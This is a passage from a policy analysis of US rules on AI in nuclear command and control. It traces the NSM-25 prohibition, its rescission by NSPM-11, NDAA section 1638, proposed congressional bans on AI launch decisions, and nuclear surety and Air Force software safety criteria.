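This is almost the wording of the Posture Review, but the framework applied it to named departments, including the Department of Energy, which a Pentagon directive cannot bind. The framework covered AI in "national security systems". Federal law defines these to include systems for the command and control of military forces, so NC3 clearly qualifies.

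The prohibition was also hard for an agency to get around. Each agency's Chief AI Officer could waive some of the framework's other requirements, but not the list of prohibited uses. Department heads could add to the list, but the framework did not let them shorten it. Changing the framework required a meeting of the deputies committee. The President could still overrule all of them, and nobody could enforce the framework in court.

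Some changes in wording made the framework's rule weaker than the Posture Review sentence it came from. The Posture Review promised to "maintain" a human, while the framework only forbade agencies to "remove" one, so it would not require adding a human to a step that had never had one. The framework also dropped the word "all" before "actions". Its rule applied only to AI, so a launch system built from fixed rules might not have been covered.

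The phrase "intent or purpose" was probably the biggest weakness. Suppose an agency installed a classifier to save two minutes, and the software was right so often that staff stopped calling the sensor sites to confirm its reports. People would have dropped out of an important step without anyone intending it. A strict official could say that the agency should have foreseen this, but the text did not require that reading.

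Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the framework prohibited any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. That summary describes an automatic launch system fairly well, but it omits the word "informing" and so leaves out the part of the rule that affected warning and advice.

### Requirements for nuclear warning software

The framework did not prohibit the classifier or the ranking tool, but both would probably have counted as "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. The framework's list of high-impact examples did not include nuclear warning, but the list was explicitly incomplete.

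Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- show that the AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives, and that its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks
- assess the quality of the data and how the system might fail
- test it in realistic conditions
- get an evaluation from someone outside the development team, as far as practicable
- train operators in its limitations and reduce the risk that they would rely on it too much
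- make particular people accountable for decisions based on it

The agency also had to keep monitoring the system and list it in an annual inventory for the President's national security adviser. These requirements were more demanding for a missile-warning classifier than Directive 3000.09, which probably does not cover it. The first requirement is especially useful because the United States already has a working warning system that any new software would have to outperform.

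A Chief AI Officer could waive one of these requirements, but not the prohibition, for up to a year if the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and could renew the waiver. Agencies had 180 days to begin complying, so the requirements were fully in force for only about 14 months before President Trump rescinded them. Agencies sent their inventories to the White House, but the framework did not require publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether any nuclear system was included.

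The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. This provision is in the section on high-impact uses, so it seems to have exempted those weapons from that section's requirements but not from the nuclear prohibition.

In another provision that mattered for nuclear command, the framework ordered that military uses of AI "shall adhere" to the Political Declaration of November 2023. The Declaration is not legally binding, but this provision made its ten measures, including senior oversight of high-consequence AI, compulsory for American agencies.

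### The statement with China

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, a few weeks after the framework came out. According to the Arms Control Association, they agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully.

This was the first time China had joined the United States in such a commitment, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep a person in control of that decision and still automate its warning system, let software write the briefing, and transmit the order without human help. Of the four example uses, the statement clearly rules out only the automatic launch system.

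The narrow wording lets each government agree that a leader should decide, without having to reveal how its warning systems work or argue about which steps are critical. Broader wording might have required both, and China had declined two months earlier to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which included the words "informing and executing".

Pranay Vaddi, then the senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, described some reluctance on the American side too. He told ChinaTalk that nuclear specialists tended to ask why they should bring AI into nuclear policy when they already had so many other problems, such as deciding how many weapons the country needs. ChinaTalk's summary calls the agreement "only the starting point". In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Scharre and Depp similarly call it a valuable first step.

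China later made a broader but vaguer statement in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put such principles into practice.

### What NSPM-11 changed

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was almost certainly associated guidance, since its opening section says it fulfils a requirement of NSM-25. The nuclear prohibition therefore ended, along with the requirements for high-impact AI and the order to follow the Political Declaration.

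NSPM-11 does not contain the word "nuclear". It prohibits agencies outright from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Two of these prohibitions resemble items in the old framework, but NSPM-11 omits that framework's nuclear prohibition.

There is no public evidence that the administration dropped the nuclear rule on purpose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Neither criticism concerns nuclear command. The rule seems most likely to have disappeared because it was part of a document the administration disliked for other reasons.

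Outside reactions also focused on other issues. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

NSPM-11 requires all AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, rather than setting specific limits. "Robustness" includes performing well outside the conditions that designers intended, as a warning classifier would have to do in a real nuclear attack. The memorandum also requires rigorous testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the government to write these policies into contracts, so they could affect how suppliers build NC3 software (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

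"Controllable" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed", which is weaker than a requirement for human control. A person can meet this definition while "on the loop", able to watch and correct the system without having to approve its actions beforehand. This could still be a useful safeguard for a missile-warning classifier. But no corrective action is possible after a missile launch, so the standard provides no protection for a system that launches missiles unless officials interpret it to require approval first.

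NSPM-11's references to the chain of command provide a better argument against an automatic launch system. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. Software is not an individual, so it could not take the place of the President or a commander. However, the memorandum instructs that AI should respect the chain of command only in its order to revise Directive 3000.09. Elsewhere it mentions the chain of command as something to safeguard but gives agencies no instructions for doing so.

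Neither idea helps much with the classifier or the ranking tool, because the chain of command determines who gives orders, while these tools affect what that person believes.

Another provision requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, prevent the use of, or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. This is sensible for nuclear warning, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a classifier during a crisis. But it also means that the government cannot rely on a company's own restrictions to keep AI out of a launch decision, and with the framework gone, the government has to set any such limit itself.

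### The replacement policy and the classified annex

NSPM-11 ordered the interagency Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the White House budget office to produce a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by September 3, 2026. This policy is the most obvious place for a new version of the nuclear prohibition.

There are two reasons to doubt that it will contain one. Under the memorandum, the drafters are to follow the rules for AI in ordinary government systems as closely as is appropriate, and there is little reason for those rules to mention a nuclear launch. The committee also specialises in cybersecurity. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reported that President Trump re-established it by a separate memorandum a week after NSPM-11, and listed its duties as setting security requirements, issuing directives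 and coordinating information-sharing. It could write good rules for the tool that defends NC3 networks, but it is an odd choice for deciding how a President should receive a nuclear warning.

The new policy does not appear to have been made public by early December 2026. Rebuilding the committee might have delayed it. Or the committee may have finished the policy and given it only to agencies, since it maintains a government portal for such documents. Until agencies receive a replacement, their only general presidential policy for AI in these systems is the broad principles of NSPM-11.

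The memorandum also provided for a classified annex by the same date, "to address sensitive national security issues". Nuclear command would fit that description, but so would intelligence collection, cyber operations and many other subjects.

### Whether the commitment survives

The published presidential rules for agencies no longer prohibit AI from replacing people in nuclear decisions. Under the old framework, a Chief AI Officer who learned of a plan to remove people from the attack-assessment process had no power to allow it. Today, the same official could cite a general statement of American policy, but no published presidential order that forbids the plan.

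Removing a prohibition does not authorise anyone to build an automated launch system, and the President's sole authority to order a launch has not changed. Directive 3000.09 would still require senior review of a fully automatic launch system unless officials waived the review.

The commitment may still stand in the Posture Review. The Review came out two years before NSM-25 and did not depend on it, so NSPM-11 did not rescind the Review. On its own, this would be weak evidence, because a new administration is unlikely to feel bound by its predecessor's nuclear strategy.

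The best evidence is the national report that the Trump administration submitted in May 2026, ahead of the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised in the report to keep a person in the loop in all cases, both when informing the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use and when carrying them out. The administration has therefore adopted the promise, including the important word "informing".

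The report came a month before NSPM-11, so it cannot show what the administration thought afterwards, although nothing in the memorandum contradicts it. As a report to a treaty conference, it also gives no instructions to STRATCOM or to the engineers who build warning software. The Arms Control Association's list of such statements, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no later American one.

The wording has also become looser. The Posture Review promised a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, while the 2026 report promises one "for informing and executing" it. A single officer in the warning process might satisfy the newer wording. The change may only have been meant to shorten the sentence, but it would suit someone who wanted to automate individual steps.

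The statement with China adds less because it does not cover warning or advice and a different President made it. It matters mainly because abandoning it would give China an excuse to do the same.

| Text | What it promises or requires | Covers warning and advice? | Force inside the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for all critical actions | Yes | Statement of policy |
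| Framework under NSM-25, October 2024 | No use of AI meant to remove a human in the loop | Yes | Binding on agencies until June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Statement of policy |
| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and executing | Yes | Statement of policy |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | AI that people can monitor and correct | Yes, as part of all national security AI | Binding on agencies, but not specific to nuclear weapons |

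The remaining possibility is that the prohibition continues in secret. It might be in the new annex, the President's classified guidance on nuclear employment, or the Pentagon's secret directives on nuclear command. This is plausible because officials would have good reason to classify detailed rules on who must confirm a warning, since they would reveal how the system works.

But the short promise has been public since 2022, and part of its purpose is to reassure other countries. A secret version could still control what officers do, but it would not reassure anyone who could not read it. The contents of an annex also can't be inferred from its existence. The possibility of a secret rule is a reason not to claim that nuclear command has no rules on AI, but it is not evidence that the prohibition is still in force.

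It appears that the promise survives but the published rule that put it into effect does not. The loss of the rule would matter most for small changes that nobody would describe as giving AI control of nuclear weapons. For example, if a contractor offered software that made a voice check with the sensor sites unnecessary, the old framework would have required an official to ask whether the check was critical to informing the President, but a public promise to a treaty conference does not.

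### The 2026 nuclear review

A new nuclear strategy could settle part of this. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has been leading the kind of review that usually follows a change of President, according to Mediafax's *SUA dezvoltă o nouă strategie nucleară*, a Romanian report based on NBC News. The draft strategy emphasised the possible use of short-range nuclear weapons in a regional war with Russia or China. Supporters said it would strengthen deterrence by giving the President more options, while critics in Congress worried that it would make nuclear use seem less forbidding.

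The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) described the strategy similarly in August. A month later, in *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War*, Cirincione (2026) wrote that officials and their allies outside government were still preparing the plans, which he strongly opposed.

The Mediafax account does not mention AI or the human-in-the-loop sentence, so it does not show whether the review will keep that sentence. The May 2026 report is a reason to expect that it will, since dropping the promise so soon after repeating it to other governments would be hard to explain. But the review may produce mainly classified guidance, and then there might be no new public sentence to compare with the old one.

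The shift towards limited war would make the exact wording of the promise more important. In a regional war that changes from hour to hour, a President with more options would have more use for software that ranks those options. The promise covers that software because it includes the word "informing". The word "terminate" would also matter more, because a limited nuclear war stays limited only if leaders can stop it.

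The warning system raises the same issue. Agahi (2026) pointed out in November, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, that early warning already relies on partly automated technology, and that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information as the Pentagon modernises it. If the new review promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the statement with China does, it would still rule out an automatic launch but would no longer promise that a person is involved in the warning that leads a President to consider a launch.

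## What Congress has said about AI and nuclear launch

Congress could restore by statute the nuclear prohibition that lapsed with NSM-25, and a later President could not undo that statute with a memorandum. Some members have sought to ban nuclear launch by AI since 2023, but Congress appears to have enacted only a statement of policy so far.

### The 2023 bill

In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. Buck was a Republican and the other three were Democrats. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders cosponsored the Senate version.

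The operative section would have barred the government from spending money, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" either "to launch a nuclear weapon" or "to select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon". Meaningful human control meant that people controlled the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of use.

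Funding bars are a natural tool for Congress because control over spending is one of its strongest powers. But this one covered only money spent to *use* an automatic launch system, so the Pentagon could arguably have designed, bought and installed one without breaking the law, as long as nobody switched it on. A bar on development would have applied years earlier, while officials were still writing budgets and contracts.

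The bill also took its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, so it had the same gaps. A system whose crews still turned the launch keys might therefore have fallen outside the ban. The bill's requirement that people control the time of use would have ruled out a machine that chose when to start a war, but only if officials had first classified the machine as an autonomous weapon.

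The missile-warning classifier, the tool that ranks strike options and the network-defence tool would all have remained legal under the bill, because none is an autonomous weapon on the usual reading. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) therefore overstated the bill's scope when it reported that the bill sought to "mandate a human element in all protocols and systems" governing nuclear weapons.

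The sponsors' findings quoted the broader promise from the Nuclear Posture Review and the first version of the Political Declaration, but the funding bar left out the word "informing". A separate "sense of Congress" added that "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should not be made by artificial intelligence". This was clearer than the funding bar but, as an expression of opinion, would not have been binding.

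The House version had 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, according to *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics. The page lists no action after the bill's introduction. The Senate sent its version to the Armed Services Committee, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the bill as defunct.

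### Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act

Congress returned to the subject in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026) describes it as one of the few bills that must pass every year, which makes it a good way to pass AI rules that would stall as separate bills.

The fiscal 2025 act, which became law in December 2024, contains a short provision on AI and nuclear weapons. The provision is titled "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence", and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces its text.

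In the first half, Congress gives its opinion that AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient to reduce collateral damage, and help model how weapons work. It adds that the government must take particular care not to make its most important strategic assets easier to compromise.

The second half is a statement of policy. It declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" in any of three ways:

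- through the functionality of weapons systems
- through the validation of communications from command authorities
- through "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons

The section does not define "nuclear safeguards". The phrase usually means international inspections that stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons, but here it evidently means the protections around American weapons and orders.

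It also doesn't define "positive human actions". The phrase most naturally means something a person must do before the process can continue, such as comparing the codes in a launch message with those in a safe, or turning a key. Failing to object doesn't qualify, so a system that launched unless an officer stopped it within 30 seconds would violate the principle, even though a person was supervising it. The principle is stricter than the "controllable" standard in NSPM-11.

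However, the principle applies only to executing a decision. The text omits the word "informing", which both the Posture Review and the NSM-25 framework included. Congress enacted it about two months after the White House published the framework, so it made permanent only the narrower half of a rule that was binding on agencies at the time.

The wording also doesn't specify how many human actions are required, or at which steps. Software could format and transmit the launch message as long as crews still had to turn their keys, and the crews wouldn't have to know anything about why the President gave the order.

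Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described section 1638 as a policy that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on in November. The two texts are closer to complements than to a single policy, because the Biden–Xi statement concerns human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while section 1638 assumes that the President makes that decision and covers what happens next.

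### How section 1638 applies to the four uses

The missile-warning classifier is mostly outside section 1638. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, reads it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over critical decisions (Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). The drafters probably intended that. But the text supports AI that strengthens the *security* of early-warning networks, which fits a tool for keeping out hackers better than one for identifying missiles. The policy statement doesn't restrict the classifier either, because detecting an attack does not execute an order.

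Section 1638 is more permissive toward the tool that ranks strike options, at least when officers use it for planning. It does not require a person to check the ranking before the President sees it.

The network-defence tool has the clearest support, though that support has a limit. The tool would compromise the validation of communications from command authorities if it blocked a genuine launch order or let a forged one through. A reviewer could cite this risk as a reason to test the tool against real message traffic before letting it act alone.

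A system that launches without any human action plainly violates the policy. The harder case is again one in which software makes the decision and crews turn the keys. The crews take positive actions, which might satisfy a literal reading of the policy, but they would be acting on a message that falsely appeared to come from the President. Validating communications is supposed to prevent this.

### A policy without a prohibition

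Section 1638 is law, but it does not require any official to do anything. It contains no deadline, reporting requirement, approval process or funding ban, and it uses "should not" where a prohibition would normally use "shall not" or "may not".

The 2023 bill would have made it unlawful for a Pentagon office to spend money on using a system that launched missiles without human action. Under section 1638, an office that installed such a system would be acting against declared US policy, but it could argue that the section imposed no duty. Encode's claim that section 1638 "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making is therefore too strong.

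Pentagon lawyers can still cite a statement of policy when they write directives or interpret an unclear rule, and congressional committees can ask officials to explain how a programme complies with it. A company would also find it awkward to propose a product that contradicted it.

A prohibition would rarely end up in court either, since nuclear programmes are secret and few outsiders could show that a violation had harmed them. In practice, agency lawyers, auditors and congressional committees enforce such rules. A prohibition helps them because they can ask a definite question, such as "Did anyone spend money on this?", which is much easier to answer than "Does this compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards?"

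### The fiscal 2026 act

The next year's act contained far more on AI. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions, many intended to speed up adoption. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a subtitle devoted to AI.

None of these provisions appears to set a rule for AI in nuclear launch. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) reviewed the bill shortly before it passed and discussed AI in intelligence, missile defence and autonomous weapons, but not in nuclear command. A few sections deal with related subjects. Toh describes sections 1061, 1513 and 1654, Lawfare covers section 1535, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* summarises the provision on the agency that looks after nuclear warheads.

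| Section | What it does | Effect on the four example uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Makes the Pentagon report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration | Reaches the launch system, if officials waive its review |
| 1513 | Requires a framework for AI security risks, such as tampering with training data | Could help protect all four if they use AI |
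| 1535 | Creates a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI | No direct effect; the committee could propose rules for any of them |
| 1654 | Reserves decisions to fire missile-defence weapons for federal employees and the armed forces | Might matter for a classifier that also guided interceptors |
| 3117 | Sets terms for AI research at the National Nuclear Security Administration | None |

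Without Section 1061, Congress might never learn that the Deputy Secretary had waived a review. But as Toh notes, the section does not limit waivers. If the reviewers approved an automatic launch system, there would be no waiver to report.

Section 1654 concerns shooting down missiles and would not apply to a nuclear strike. Its purpose was to stop companies from selling missile defence as a subscription and controlling the weapons themselves. Because it reserves "targeting, launch authorization, and engagement" for federal employees and soldiers, a literal reader might take it as a ban on automated missile defence, but the Pentagon does not seem to read it as a limit on automation. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told senators that the planned Golden Dome missile shield "has an autonomous element to it", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous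 Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

### The Senate committee's rules for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026, five days after President Trump signed NSPM-11. Its version of the fiscal 2027 act would forbid using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

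This wording improves on the 2023 bill. It concerns the decision, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine counts as an autonomous weapon. Software that made the decision and sent it to human crews would be illegal even though the crews turned the keys. The ban covers autonomy as well as AI, so it probably also applies to a launch system built from fixed rules. The word "detonation" matters for uncrewed craft because, without it, the wording would allow an officer to send out a nuclear-armed submarine drone and let software decide whether to explode the weapon.

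The ban would not affect the classifier or the network-defence tool, since neither makes the decision. Its effect on the ranking tool is less certain. On a broad reading, a President who consults a ranked list could be using AI "for" a decision to launch. The narrower reading, that the ban only forbids AI from making the decision itself, is more likely, because the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2 proposal to forbid AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons.

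The committee also voted to write the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law. It kept the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to explain what that requires. Covered systems would need:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic used to select targets

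According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would require operators and commanders to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee endorsed the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, and none of this is a general ban on them.

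Putting the review into a statute would prevent the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board from waiving the tests, because the board can only waive testing requirements that don't come from a statute. It would also prevent the Pentagon from dropping the review in the revision that NSPM-11 ordered. Enforcing the tests might be harder, because the committee gave that job to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

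The text mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on June 8. Republicans on the committee agreed to include it in the base text of the defence bill, so the nuclear ban had support from both parties at that stage.

The definitions could still change. The text of another Democratic bill, by Senator Adam Schiff, covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. This is much broader than Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous only if it both selects and engages targets. Under the bill's definition, software that only identified targets could count as autonomous if it was part of a weapon system, which would reopen the question of whether the rules cover nuclear warning.

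### Where the bill stands

The House passed its own $1.15 trillion version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly in the House committee's text, but mentions no nuclear rule. Both committees want some form of AI incident reporting, so that idea is more likely to survive negotiations than the nuclear ban, which appears to be only in the Senate text.

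The Senate bill has been stuck for reasons unrelated to AI. On July 14, a motion to begin debate received 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it to protest the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026).

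The November elections made the outcome harder to predict. Democrats won both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that members still had to negotiate and pass a final act. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that the act would be settled together with defence spending, which faced a December 11 deadline.

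No final act appears to have become law by early December. If this Congress ends without one, the bill will expire and the ban will have to be reintroduced. It might still pass in the next Congress, because the Democrats who wrote most of the Senate text would then be in the majority. The present Congress could also pass a stripped-down bill that omits the ban.

### The case for a statute

The main argument for a statute is that it lasts. President Trump's withdrawal of NSM-25 ended its nuclear prohibition but left section 1638 in place. Section 1638 imposes no duties, but it is now the only published text above the level of a Pentagon policy that addresses AI in nuclear launch and still has formal legal standing inside the government. A President who wanted to remove a binding statutory ban would have to persuade Congress, in public, that machines should be allowed to launch nuclear weapons.

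Unlike a Pentagon directive, a statute could also bind the President and the Department of Energy. Contractors would know what the government could not lawfully buy. Other countries could read the statute too, and a promise to China that humans will control launch decisions is more credible if American law requires it.

A ban on automatic launch systems would disrupt very little, because nobody in the Pentagon is publicly asking for one. Rules of this kind are also easiest to pass before anyone has a programme to defend.

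### The case against, and the replies

Opponents can argue that a ban on letting machines make launch decisions would interfere with the President's command of the armed forces. It is uncertain how far Congress can direct a commander in chief's use of the weapons it has paid for. For most launch decisions this objection is weak, because the ban would leave every option open to the President. It would arguably also protect his authority by keeping software from making the decision.

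Congress also often legislates on nuclear forces. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a prohibition on reducing the number of land-based missiles and a limit on funds until the Pentagon reports on its plans for an airborne command post. Congress has a well-established power to decide which systems to fund, so a ban on building an automatic launch system would probably be easier to defend legally than an order about how to conduct a war.

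The objection is stronger if a President fears that a surprise attack would kill him and everyone who could succeed him, and wants a machine that would retaliate automatically. The ban would take that option away. He could still delegate authority to officers in advance, as Presidents apparently did with the NORAD commander, and the Posture Review says enough American weapons would survive a first strike. The officers might also be killed or cut off, so the ban does have a drawback, but it seems small compared with the danger of a machine that could retaliate against an attack that never happened.

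A ban could also discourage useful warning tools. Even if the text covered only the decision to launch, cautious lawyers might reject a classifier because its output could lead to that decision. The confusion that Chris McGuire complained about suggests this could happen. The statute could address this by explicitly permitting AI for detecting attacks, defending networks and preparing information for human decision-makers. Section 1638 already has some such language, though its sentence on early warning would need to be clearer.

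There is also a case against fixing technical rules in law. Michael told senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that the policy should change more often as threats and technology develop. He has a point about testing methods and definitions. The 2023 bill would have used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as it stood on the day of enactment, and engineers might have found it outdated within a few years. But a law that automatically adopted each new version of the definition would be worse, because the Pentagon could then narrow the statute by revising its own directive.

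Congress can avoid both problems by directly banning machines from making the launch decision, as the Senate committee did, and leaving the details of testing to the Pentagon. Congress also amends defence law every year, at least when the annual bill passes. New technology is not a good reason to expect the basic rule to need changing. A better classifier might justify revising a test standard, but it would not make letting software order a nuclear strike any more sensible.

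The most serious weakness of the proposed ban is that it does not cover warning and advice, so a President could still order a strike because of a false alarm from software. Congress could reduce that risk by restoring the word "informing" and requiring a named officer to confirm any AI-generated warning before it reaches the President. The Pentagon could then use the classifier but could not remove the officer to save time. The likely objection is that confirmation uses some of the few minutes available, though the existing process already includes human checks.

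## Nuclear surety rules that apply whether or not a system uses AI

Nuclear weapons already have strict rules of their own, which makes a new statute less important. Software that arms or launches a US nuclear weapon must meet much tougher requirements than those in Directive 3000.09 or the AI ethical principles. These requirements apply to software of every kind, so they don't need to mention AI. They are the best argument against the claim that existing rules leave a gap for AI in nuclear command. That argument is largely right about the weapons themselves, but much weaker for the systems that warn and advise the President.

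The Pentagon calls this subject nuclear surety, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

### The version in force

On December 17, 2024, the Pentagon cancelled its 2013 directive on surety, number 3150.02, and issued an instruction with the same number, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which appears to be the current version. The instruction still states that only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and it defines a nuclear weapon system in almost the same way. An Under Secretary approved the instruction, whereas the Deputy Secretary had signed the directive, but it binds the same parts of the Pentagon.

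The main change was to the four surety standards, the basic rules that everything else has to follow. The old standards had "not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960", according to the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* (2024).

Under the Department of Defense instruction, however, the new standards do not take effect until the Pentagon publishes new implementing rules and the armed services revise their own. The Air Force manual on nuclear software that was online in July 2026 still contained the old standards, so Air Force engineers were probably still following them.

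### The four standards

In plain words, the 2024 standards require measures to ensure that:

1. an accident does not cause a nuclear explosion, even if a crew has to jettison a weapon
2. nobody deliberately prepares, arms, launches or releases a weapon without a valid order
3. no weapon arms or launches by mistake, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones
4. nobody gains access to a weapon or interferes with it, physically or digitally, in a way that could lead to its loss or unauthorised use

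Only the fourth standard has changed much. The 2013 Department of Defense directive required only "adequate security", while the new standard explicitly covers attacks through software. Both versions define "prevent" as making an event less likely, not as ruling it out.

The Department of Energy has parallel rules for the warheads. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order dated August 5, describes surety as a responsibility that the two departments share. A companion order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), covers protection against both unauthorised use and "denial of authorized use", so a weapon that does not respond to a valid order is a failure under these rules too.

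These rules protect against launches the President did not order. Like Directive 3000.09, they do little to prevent a strike he orders because of a false warning, since the order would be valid and nobody would have broken any of the four standards.

The standards also do not clearly rule out automatic launch. The second standard allows a launch "when directed by competent authority", and a President who had ordered officers to switch on an automatic launch system could claim to have given that direction in advance. The more detailed rules for software are a better safeguard against this.

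### Command and control, and the two-person rule

The instruction says very little about nuclear command and control. It calls the safety, security and control of these systems "of paramount importance" and, like the old directive, refers to the secret S-5210.81. It makes an assistant secretary responsible for the physical security of the most important command facilities and platforms, and it requires the Pentagon's operational testing office to report independently on whether command and control systems would survive a realistic attack. Neither duty covers the accuracy of the information those systems deliver.

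The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, so that each can notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Defense assumes this rule in the public instruction and also bars people with access to "Sigma 14" information, which describes how someone might cause an unauthorised detonation, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. The department must also keep evaluating the reliability of everyone involved in nuclear weapon operations.

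Software could not serve as one of the two people, because the rule applies to personnel. But the instruction defines access to a weapon as being close enough to tamper with or damage it. The rule therefore does not require two people to check a missile warning or a ranked list of strike options, and it does not limit the President, who decides alone.

### Human intent in Air Force software

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (manual 91-119, 2020). The manual is mandatory and covers the Air Force's nuclear weapon systems. It does not cover the Navy's submarines, for which the Navy has to set its own criteria.

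The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor the use of, or make safe a nuclear weapon. It also applies to software that exchanges data with such software.

The manual's central idea is the Critical Signal, a message or action that helps ready a weapon for use or makes it safe again. Every signal that readies a weapon must start with a deliberate act by an authorised person, which the manual calls "human intent". Software may send the final signal to launch or release a weapon by itself, but only after two separate human actions that nobody could perform by accident. One person may be able to perform both, so this is different from the two-person rule.

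The rules are meant to make stopping a launch or release easier than starting one. One human action must be enough to cancel a signal at any time before launch or release, and commands to make a weapon safe take priority over all other messages. Designers are also supposed to avoid systems that prepare a weapon automatically unless an operator intervenes, so having an operator "on the loop", with the power to object, is a poor substitute for requiring the operator to act.

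### How the Air Force certifies the code

The Department of the Air Force process has roughly seven steps:

1. The office that manages the weapon system maps every Critical Signal from the human action that starts it to the function it activates. It lists each component on the way, what that component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal.
2. The map shows which software is "nuclear critical". This is software that can start a Critical Signal, change it in a way that matters, or block a command to make the weapon safe. Software that only passes along an encrypted signal it cannot read does not count.
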